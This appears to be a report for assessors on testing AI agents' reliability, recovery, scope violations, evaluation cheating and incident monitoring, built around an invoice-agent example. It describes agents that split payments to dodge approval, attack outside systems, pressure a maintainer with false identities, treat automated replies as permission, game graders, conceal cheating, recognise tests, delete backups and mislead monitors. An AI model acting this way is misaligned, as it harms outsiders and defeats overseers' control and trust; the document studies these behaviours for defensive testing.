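*Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which Princeton University researchers submitted to CAISI in March 2026, argues that unreliable behaviour is a security risk even without an attacker. For example, an agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases isn't enforcing the company's policy.

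The filing estimates that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and says no current agent comes close. The researchers consider it implausible that agents will get there within a few years without research aimed at reliability, because the last few failures are much harder to remove than the first. Extending the recent trend in a straight line might suggest that timeline, but it doesn't account for this difficulty.

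If the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, 99.9% reliability means ten failures a month, while 99.999% means about one every ten months. Showing 99.999% reliability also takes about 300,000 failure-free runs, compared with about 3,000 for 99.9%.

The filing doesn't derive the range or specify whether it applies per task, per action or per hour of operation, so the range is better treated as an informed comparison with other industries than as a measured requirement. The definition of failure also matters. An agent that stops and asks for help on 5% of its tasks may be acceptable if staff can take over in time. A power company could reasonably demand 99.999% reliability in avoiding dangerous actions and much lower reliability in finishing tasks unaided.

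### One faulty agent in a group

If the company adds a second agent to approve the invoice agent's payments, testers could change an amount in the invoice agent's report from $1,900 to $19,000 and see whether the second agent objects. If the second agent reads only the report, it has nothing to compare the amount with. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that an error "gains authority each time an agent relays it" and recommends injecting faults where one agent hands work to another.

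The arrangement of agents can affect how much damage faulty ones do. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems and on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. This was the best result, and the models are now old, but it suggests that a reviewing agent can be worth its cost.

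A reviewer helps less if it shares the first agent's bad information. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) injected errors into six group workflows that answered factual questions. Accuracy was lower when the error was in the task given to all the agents than when it reached only one. If both of the company's agents look up orders in the same corrupt database, the second may approve the first agent's mistakes.

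The same researchers tried to use individual agents' responses to errors to predict how errors would affect a whole group. Their method ranked the effects well, with a correlation of about 0.84 between predictions and measurements, but it predicted the size of the effects only slightly better than simpler methods did. Testers could use it to choose which connections to test first, but they would still need to run the tests.

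*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of agents built on language models were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents, but this doesn't show that a group is more reliable than a single agent. Real outages can cause several faults at once, so *MA-Mesh* (2026) includes a test that interrupts agents mid-task while corrupting their prompts and messages.

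### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

To test whether staff can stop the invoice agent, testers give the stop command when it is halfway through 20 payments, then count the payments that still go through. Even if the agent has stopped, the bank may still process payments already in its queue, or a second agent may continue the batch. The testers should repeat this with a model that ignores the command. If the agent keeps paying, the company needs a way to stop it that does not depend on the model, such as cancelling the agent's bank credentials.

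To test the backups, the testers delete records in a copy of the accounts, restore them and compare the result with the original. They record how long the restoration took and how much recent work was lost, and check that the agent's credentials can't delete the backup. Restoring last night's backup also erases today's correct entries, so staff need a separate record of those.

Staff can often reverse one transaction without restoring everything, for example by cancelling a wrong accounting entry with an offsetting one. To test both the staff and the agent's log, testers can plant ten wrong entries among several hundred correct ones and ask staff to find and reverse them using only the log.

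An interrupted payment needs a more careful test. If every payment carries a unique number and the bank accepts each number only once, the agent can safely resend the request. Engineers call such an action idempotent because repeating it has no further effect. But if the server crashes after the payment but before the agent updates the accounts, resending the payment won't add the missing entry.

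*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) studies faults in an agent's tool actions by fixing the model's proposed actions in advance, then measuring what happens in the target system. This separates weaknesses in the surrounding software from the model's mistakes. A company could do the same with a simulated bank.

Some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, may be impossible to reverse. If an agent leaks a supplier's home address, the company can't undo the disclosure the way it can change a leaked password. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe a proposal from the software company Elastic for monitoring that isolates a suspicious agent and rolls back its changes before the damage spreads. That would help with the accounts but not with the address. For irreversible actions, testers should check that a limit or a requirement for human approval stops the agent before it acts.

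### How long recovery takes

Few recovery times have been published, and the existing figures cover only part of what a company needs to know. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,202 errors that agents made while operating a computer. The agents corrected 659 of them (54.8%) without help, typically within two steps. These errors were the agents' own mistakes rather than injected faults. The step counts also don't show how long recovery took, because a step can take a second or several minutes.

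*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) puts the time an ordinary agent takes to recover from a failed tool at 1 to 2.5 seconds. This seems to be an estimate based on three to five model calls of 300 to 500 milliseconds each. The paper also describes combined failures from which a system never recovered, finishing its work without reporting that steps were missing. An average recovery time would leave out these cases, as with undetected incidents.

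*MTTR-A* (2025) proposes a standard measure of recovery time for groups of agents. No published study seems to measure how long an organisation takes to return to normal after a deployed agent has damaged its records. An organisation can measure this by staging the damage on a copy of its systems and timing how long staff take to notice and repair it.

### What task success leaves out

Most of these benchmarks mainly measure whether the agent still completes its task. NIST's definition of resilience also covers degrading safely and returning to normal function, but many tests would fail an agent that safely held an invoice during an outage. Zhu and colleagues partly avoid this by giving credit when an agent stops because a permanent fault has left it no other way to complete the task.

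Return to normal gets even less attention. After the database comes back, the agent should process each held invoice exactly once. Testers could check this in an afternoon, but benchmarks that stop when the task ends don't cover it. An assessor who cites one of these benchmarks under MEASURE 2.7 should record that safe degradation or return to normal still needs a test.

### Ordinary engineering or new tests

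All this can reasonably be seen as ordinary reliability engineering. More than a decade ago, Netflix was shutting down its own servers at random to see whether its service survived, and backups and unique payment numbers are even older. Much of the work also lies outside the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that recovery is currently left to the software that calls a tool, even though some companies already have gateways that intercept the traffic. A company could handle simple retries at the gateway without changing its agent.

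Those who want new tests point to the agent's own behaviour. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) explains that existing fault-injection tools check whether a system withstands a failure, not how an agent responds to it. An agent may respond differently each time, and it may accept a wrong value and explain it away. The Frontier Model Forum asked CAISI to develop repeatable ways of measuring agents' reliability, which suggests that its members find existing methods inadequate.

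Researchers at Princeton University combine the two positions. They argue that the AI RMF and SP 800-53 don't fully address reliability, but they take their remedy from older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated failures that no attacker caused as a serious risk.

The invoice agent needs both kinds of test. A few conventional tests are enough to verify the bank's check for duplicate payment numbers, as they were for the agent's permissions. Estimating how often the model will hold an invoice when the order data look wrong takes hundreds of runs. The company can avoid some of those runs by replacing the model's judgement with a rule, such as refusing any payment when the order data are more than a day old.

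## Tests of agents that break rules without an attacker

The invoice agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it and all its tools work. Suppose a clerk has to approve any payment above $5,000, and the finance manager tells the agent to clear a backlog by Friday. The clerk is away, so the agent pays a $9,000 invoice in two payments of $4,500. The right supplier gets the right amount, but the agent has taken an uninstructed action that bypasses a control the company uses to catch fraud.

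A hijacking test would miss the split payment because no attacker is involved. To find such behaviour, evaluators give the agent a legitimate task and a stated scope, then count the actions outside that scope. The simplest measure is the scope violation rate, the share of runs with at least one violation. This rate depends heavily on what the evaluators decided before the test.

### What to decide before the test

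The scope has to be specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether the agent left it. A reviewer can check a rule like "Never divide an invoice into smaller payments" against the bank's log, but "Pay the backlog sensibly" is too vague to check.

The evaluators also have to decide how much of the scope to tell the agent. An agent that splits a payment to stay under the approval limit has disregarded a rule if its instructions forbid split payments. If they mention only the limit, it has failed to work out what the limit is for. The company needs to know about both failures, since its real instructions will leave things out, but it should report them separately. CAISI found that it had left out some rules and made others too broad. On the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench, for example, it had banned agents from looking up any additional information about a flaw, although it considered reading the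 software's source code legitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating every rule that evaluators intend to enforce, and no others.

A test that gives an agent too little access can miss rule-breaking, because the agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. If the simulated bank rejects every second payment on an invoice, for example, the test can't show whether the agent would have completed a split payment. But too much access can put outsiders at risk. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, and in cyber evaluations it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. Evaluators should also check that agents have the access they intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a test in which the internet was off, but a setup error still put the models further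 inside a simulated network than the researchers had planned.

Finally, someone has to judge the violations, preferably a reviewer who didn't build the agent. The reviewer needs a rule for failed attempts and for runs with several violations. Two reviewers could mark the same sample of records separately to show how often the scope leaves room for disagreement.

### AISI's runs of July 2026

A routine test of hacking ability showed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) how much these decisions matter. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

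The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI (2026). The instructions didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI had intended the agents to attack only systems inside the simulated networks.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that several attempts came close to succeeding. The agents were still trying to solve their assigned puzzle. Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct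 "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

Agents went out of scope in ten of the 122 runs (8.2%), with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, along with public messages offering to collaborate. The rate also varied widely between models. Agents went out of scope in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. The overall rate would probably have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

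The 8% is not a usable estimate of the rate in ordinary deployment. Unlike an invoice agent, these agents had orders to hack something, and they lacked the filters that customers get. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its scope. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards breaking rules, though agents also broke rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, but a company with thousands of runs a day might still see violations.

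The incident also provides some evidence about resilience. AISI isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert on 28 July. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun as early as 25 July, so detection may have taken as long as three days. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert, because AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. AISI has since said it will add such monitoring and require a justification for internet access.

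### The September simulation

AISI later tested for similar behaviour in a simulation that put no real project or person at risk. On 28 September, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked Astra for such an attack, and the software it attacked was outside the scope of the test.

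AISI tested Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If there were 48 runs per model, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

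Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to an agent that has been told the obvious routes failed. Testing under this condition is a sensible way to look for rule-breaking, but most runs in ordinary use don't start with such a summary.

AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

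Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It's debatable whether an attack after such a reply is a violation. A company that tests its invoice agent should decide in advance how the simulated clerk will answer, and should include runs in which the clerk refuses, because an agent that obeys a refusal is much safer than one that carries on anyway.

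### One model, four different rates

OpenAI's own results put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. AISI had also measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to a goal. Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports. Sol therefore has at least four violation rates:

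| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% of runs |
| AISI's runs of 25–28 July | An unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% of runs |
| AISI's September simulation | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% of the time |

These results could all be correct, because the tests used different tasks and scopes, and an agent can go beyond its target without completing an attack. That last difference may also explain part of the reversal. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill, and Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so it could complete more attacks even if it attempted them no more often. Astra may also have learned to respect the kind of boundary in OpenAI's test without applying the same restraint in AISI's simulation. An assessor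 can't choose between the two models on either result alone, and needs the test that most resembles what her own agent will do.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can also score well by exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, which NIST's centre, CAISI, calls "evaluation cheating". One form is the solution contamination described earlier, in which the agent finds the answer during the test. The other is "grader gaming", in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task, as GPT-4o did when it overwhelmed a server.

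CAISI searched its old logs and found successful cheating in 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench and 4.8% from its version of CVE-Bench. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it found solution contamination in 0.1% of logs and grader gaming in 0.2%. All of these figures are lower bounds.

CAISI's figures aren't comparable with AISI's rates, which include failed attempts. CAISI also counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent had a rule against it. NIST says this standard is right for judging whether a measurement is valid, but that a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions is a separate issue. A scope violation rate addresses that willingness, so it should count only actions outside a scope that the evaluators wrote down.

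Cheating can distort a security assessment by making a model look better at hacking than it is or, in a scope test, by making an agent look more obedient than it is. If the scoring program for the invoice backlog checks only that each supplier received the right total, it counts the split payment as correct. The test then overstates the agent's utility and understates its violation rate.

Scoring agents only on task completion puts obedient agents at a disadvantage. Suppose that 10 of 50 invoices can't be paid without breaking a rule. An agent that obeys every rule completes 40, or 80%, and one that breaks rules to pay the other 10 completes all 50. If the evaluators count every run with a violation as a failure, as CAISI suggests they might where rule-breaking is common, both agents score 80%. Their violation rates, 0% and 20%, then show the difference.

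Evaluators can deliberately set impossible tasks to test whether agents cheat. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that any success had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI, by contrast, found no clear link between capability and cheating in its hacking tests. All five models it tested cheated, including GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI suggests that training methods matter as well as ability. Five models are probably too few to establish whether more capable models cheat more.

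Evaluators find cheating mostly by reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. There are usually too many for people to read, so another language model screens them first. CAISI began with model reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the results, and refined the criteria. It also gave the reviewers the intended solution, which helped them recognise unintended ones, and combined the judgments of several reviewers.

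AISI used a similar monitor and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed. Evaluators can use this estimate to correct the measured rate of violations. If a monitor flags 12% of runs, catches 80% of the runs with violations and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 15%.

Asking the agent what it did is much less reliable. When AISI questioned models afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left the cheating out of their written reasoning too. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. For the invoice agent, the bank's log is better evidence than the agent's own account.

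### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The clues that reveal a test can be hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed test environments) had identified AISI by name, despite initial countermeasures. The agent had also inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

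An agent that recognises a test may follow the rules more carefully than it would in real use, which makes the measured violation rate too low. It may also break rules more freely because nothing in a simulation is real, and the rate is then too high. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results. It still concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

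In the July runs, by contrast, the people and projects were real. AISI's evidence was mixed, and it couldn't establish when the agents understood this. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. In a test by the security company Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. The model had wrong information about its scope, so this is weak evidence that it would knowingly attack a real site. But it does show that an agent can mistake a live system for a test, so believing it was in a test is only a partial excuse.

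Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness by searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this finds only the cases that the agent writes down. They can also run the same task in a more realistic setting and compare the results. Suppose the invoice agent breaks a rule in 4 of 200 runs when the suppliers have names like "Test Supplier 1", and in 16 of 200 when the invoices are disguised copies of real ones. The increase from 2% to 8% is unlikely to be due to chance, and the agent may have been more careful because the first invoices looked artificial. The agent may also have broken the rule more often because the real invoices were harder to process, so the evaluators should keep the amounts and the orders the same in both versions.

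Comparison with actual use is better still, but the company can make it only after deployment begins. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only when staff began using it internally under monitoring. Long runs on a live network had been hard to reproduce in the 24-hour review that preceded this use.

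### Whether this belongs under "secure" or "safe"

There is no agreement on which NIST characteristic these results belong to. CAISI counted such behaviour as a security risk in its January notice. Apollo Research, which studies models that pursue goals against their developers' wishes, took the same view in its reply. It asked NIST to advance the science of testing for such behaviour, including methods for dealing with evaluation awareness, as part of securing agents. But in advice to the US Department of War and the intelligence agencies, Apollo Research called the behaviour a failure of "reliability" and "governability", terms from those agencies' own frameworks.

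The practical reason to treat unprompted rule-breaking as a matter of "secure" is that the same controls limit the damage whether an agent was hijacked or broke the rules on its own. Narrow permissions, network limits and monitoring work even when nobody knows why the agent misbehaved. In July, AISI's security team found the problem and declared a security incident before anyone had worked out the cause.

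The reason to treat such behaviour separately is that the remedies differ in part. A company can't fix an agent's disregard for rules by blocking an attacker. AISI considers training models not to cheat the more fundamental solution, though not an easy one. Only developers can do that training. OpenAI likewise reports how well Astra stays within its authorised scope as a matter of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. If a company treats all of this as a security problem, its staff may keep adding restrictions without asking the developer why the model needs them.

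Another difficulty is that NIST defines security in terms of protecting the AI system itself. The split payment fits that definition reasonably well because it undermined a control on the company's own payments. The July runs fit less well because the systems at risk belonged to outsiders, as in the breaches of Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare statistics portal. An agent can attack someone else's software while its operator's data stay confidential and intact. NIST's definition of "safe" includes danger to property, so it may cover harm to outsiders better.

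AISI is analysing its incident from both a cybersecurity and an alignment perspective, and a company could reasonably do the same with its test results. The company needs to run the test only once but should record the result under both MEASURE 2.6 and 2.7. If the invoice agent splits payments in 3% of runs, the entry for 2.7 would give that rate, the stated scope and any control that limits the damage, such as a bank rule that adds up all payments on the same invoice. Under 2.6, the company would also have to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance.

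## Incident reports and the monitoring of running agents

Incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and monitoring helps a company notice them while it can still limit the damage. However, companies mostly decide for themselves which incidents to publish, and they rarely report how often their agents ran without trouble.

### What five incidents reveal

The best-known incident of 2026 occurred in July, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* summarises OpenAI's account of the breach. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* covers OpenAI's breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and several incidents at Anthropic. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes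 how an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. The table also includes the hijacked agent that leaked data from GitHub after reading a planted bug report.

| Incident | Failed safeguard | Time to detection | Known harm | Test that could have found the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub leak | Separation of instructions from data | Unclear | Data leaked from private repositories | Adaptive hijacking test |
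| Hugging Face breach | Isolation from the internet; monitoring | About a week after the attack | Code run on dozens of servers; credentials stolen | Attempt to leave the test environment with monitors on |
| Medicare portal breach | Unclear | At most 84 days | Unclear | Containment test; notification drill |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Isolation from the internet | 72 days in one case | Malicious package installed on 15 outside systems | Connection check before each run |
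| PocketOS deletion | Limits on deletion; protection of backups | Unclear | Production database and backups deleted | Attempt to delete a backup with the agent's credentials |

Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably caused it. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour in July, but it hadn't switched them on for its internal hacking evaluations. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

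OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. According to Diario TI, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff might therefore have had over a day to stop the agents. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, after expanding its monitoring in response to this incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would detect a new one.

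A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and the monitors detected it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is one detected case, so it doesn't show how many incidents the monitors missed.

An assessor could have found the gap in July by asking which evaluations the monitors covered. Isolation is harder to check. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach, but that controlling more capable agents isn't a solved problem. Testing the isolation would have been worthwhile, but a pass couldn't have ruled out a more capable agent finding another way out.

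Anthropic's problem was simpler. A misunderstanding with its evaluation partner led to a setup error that gave its agents internet access. Trying to load a web page from one of the machines would have exposed the mistake in a minute. An assessor might also have gotten two different answers by asking each company who was responsible for isolating the machines.

The 84 days in the Medicare case run from the breach until OpenAI notified Australia, so they include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to report it. A drill can measure reporting time alone. Testers give staff a log that shows an agent inside another organization's system, then time how long staff take to reach someone there who can act.

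At PocketOS, an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. A review of its permissions would have found this weakness regardless of how the agent behaved. Testers could have given the agent a bad password on a copy of the system, but they might have missed the weakness if the agent reacted harmlessly during the test.

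Most of the known causes are ordinary, such as an unexpected connection or an overly broad permission. This supports reviewing controls before doing anything more elaborate, although ordinary causes may also be the easiest for investigators to find and companies to admit.

### The key practices of October 2026

NIST published its guidance on uninstructed actions on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

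- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, tell them the scope of the task, and rehearse the response.
- **Detect:** monitor the agents and test the monitors.
- **Respond:** preserve the evidence and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify containment before restarting any agent.
- **Report:** inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The company with the invoice agent would have to choose among the practices, because some, such as those for stopping an agent from copying its own model, are of little use to a company that rents the model from a developer.

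A control incident occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. The PocketOS deletion could therefore qualify even if nobody had told the agent to leave the backups alone. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

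If the invoice agent pays $9,000 in two halves to avoid a clerk's approval, it has defeated a human oversight measure, and the agencies list unauthorised payments among their examples of control incidents. If the bank rejects both halves, the event is probably a near-miss. It is less clear whether a single split payment to the right supplier is "significant". The agencies ask organisations to set criteria and severity scores in advance, but leave developing such scores to future work. An assessor should ask for the company's criteria before she looks at its incident count, because a company with a high threshold will report fewer incidents.

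### Why prompt injection is excluded

NIST, NSA and CISA don't count an action as uninstructed if an attacker directed it through a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. The GitHub leak would therefore be a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. An agent can also cause both kinds of incident at once, as when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative.

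The exclusion makes some sense, because a company has to deal with an attacker in one case and with its agent's own behaviour in the other, but it is hard to apply during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, which points out that investigators usually don't know an agent's intent at that stage, though they have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. Even for the Hugging Face breach, accounts of the motive differ. AI as Normal Technology writes that the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them, while Lebanon24 reports that they were trying to get solutions to problems they couldn't solve.

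Suppose the invoice agent pays $19,000 for a $1,900 order. It may have obeyed a hidden instruction or misread a decimal point. Staff can tell which only if they kept the invoice exactly as the model received it. It makes sense to stop the payments first, classify the incident later, and count incidents separately when nobody could establish the cause. Omitting those incidents would make the company's record look better than it should.

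Incidents involving groups of agents are also hard to classify. In UK AISI's July 2026 runs, later agents used materials that an earlier one had left behind. If one agent's message leads another to break a rule, the operator didn't send the message, and it's debatable whether the agent that did is an adversary. An assessor could treat the whole chain as one control incident and record how many agents took part.

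### Checking monitors, shutdown and containment

An assessor can turn many of the recommended practices into tests. The following checks draw on the agencies' text and on summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA (*NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The assessor would run them on a copy of the invoice agent's system with a simulated bank.

| Practice | Check |
|---|---|
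| Test the monitors | Stage violations and record the share detected and the time to each alert |
| Keep agents away from monitors and logs | Use the agent's credentials to try to edit a log entry and silence an alert |
| Place canaries, decoys that an agent would touch only outside its scope | Touch each one and confirm that the alert reaches a person |
| Plan for monitor outages | Disconnect the monitor and see whether the agent follows the shutdown policy |
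| Pause similar agents after an incident | Trigger an alert in one copy and check whether the others pause |
| Revoke credentials the agent accessed | Try them at every service after the shutdown |
| Restrict network access | Try to reach an unapproved address from the agent's machine |
| Use single-use infrastructure | Leave a harmless file in one run and look for it in the next |
| Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident against the repaired system |

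Checks on credentials and network rules produce nearly the same result each time, so a few attempts are enough. Monitors that rely on a language model need many more attempts. If the assessor stages 20 violations and the monitor detects 18, its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The assessor also needs to test the monitor on ordinary invoices, because a monitor that raised an alert for every payment would detect all 20 violations.

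The agencies recommend assuming that an agent's output might contain an attack on the monitor. Some of the staged violations should therefore include misleading text, such as a false claim that the finance manager approved the payment. If the monitor accepts the claim without checking the approval record, anyone who can influence the agent's output may be able to prevent the monitor from raising an alarm.

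Replaying an incident only shows whether the new controls would have stopped the same sequence of actions, so the assessor should also change the order of the steps, the amounts and the tools. In the recovery stage, the agencies also want a record of the decision to restart and of the remaining risk. The assessor can check who signed it and whether the replay took place beforehand.

National Law Review reports that the agencies call for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that allow investigators to reconstruct what an agent did, including the actions that controls rejected. The assessor needs to test these logs separately, and could do so by picking ten payments at random and asking staff to trace each from the invoice to the bank using only the logs. Rejected actions deserve particular attention because they can reveal a problem with the agent even when the company has lost nothing. For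 example, the bank may have refused 50 attempts by the agent to add a payee last month.

### Third parties and identity logs

The criticism in TechRadar comes from the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. He notes that none of the organisations affected by the incidents between July and October was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so they offer the victims little guidance. The practices do tell developers to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. But an affected organisation also has to find the damage, and its own records may be gone by the time it looks.

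Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. A victim that learned of a breach after 84 days, as in the Medicare case, would have six days to save the relevant entries. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, which is longer than a 90-day log would last. An assessor should therefore check how long a company keeps its logs, even if the company doesn't use agents. The same review could include a question from SANS Institute, which trains security staff: if a supplier's internal test breaches your systems, does your response plan cover whom to call, what to request and what you owe your customers?

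Mitiga's executive also objects that the practices name four layers to monitor (the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network) but leave out identity. An identity log records which account or access token performed an action. The service that receives the request usually keeps this log, which for the invoice agent is the bank. Even if the agent altered its own records, it couldn't change the bank's, so the bank's log is some of the best evidence an investigator can have.

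By contrast, BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the same guidance, although the agencies seldom use the word. Both companies sell security services, so neither is a neutral judge. They seem to be discussing different things, since the practices include a good deal on limiting and revoking an agent's access and less on using identity records to detect misuse.

The agencies' advice on revocation also has a gap, because it covers only the credentials under an organisation's own control. OpenCode, whose hosted service stores users' keys to other AI providers, found in October that some of these keys had leaked. It said that 1.4% of users were affected, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder who had to request this might not know about the leak. The assessor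 could ask for a list of every credential the invoice agent can use, with the name of the person able to revoke each one, and time how long staff take to produce it.

### The difficulties of monitoring a deployed agent

The October practices assume that an organisation can monitor its agents well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why many find this difficult. The report draws on three 2025 workshops and 87 papers. It collects expert views, so it identifies obstacles but does not measure how common they are.

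They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the invoice agent, functionality monitoring would check whether it still pays the right amounts, operational monitoring would check whether the service is available, and security monitoring would look for attacks and misuse. A company that watched only for attacks could miss a resilience problem, such as a slow rise in wrong payments after a model update.

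Monitoring is hard partly because nobody may know at the time whether a payment is correct. A supplier might complain about a missing payment a month later, while one who was overpaid might never mention it. The company could have a person check a random sample of payments. If it checked 300 of the month's 10,000 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 100 payments. Random checks are therefore good for finding common faults but likely to miss rare frauds.

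Logs are also scattered. The email service, the model's developer, the company's server and the bank may each hold part of the record of a single payment. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the main barriers to monitoring operations. The company could attach the same reference number to every step, but its suppliers would have to cooperate. An assessor can check whether this works when she asks staff to trace the ten payments.

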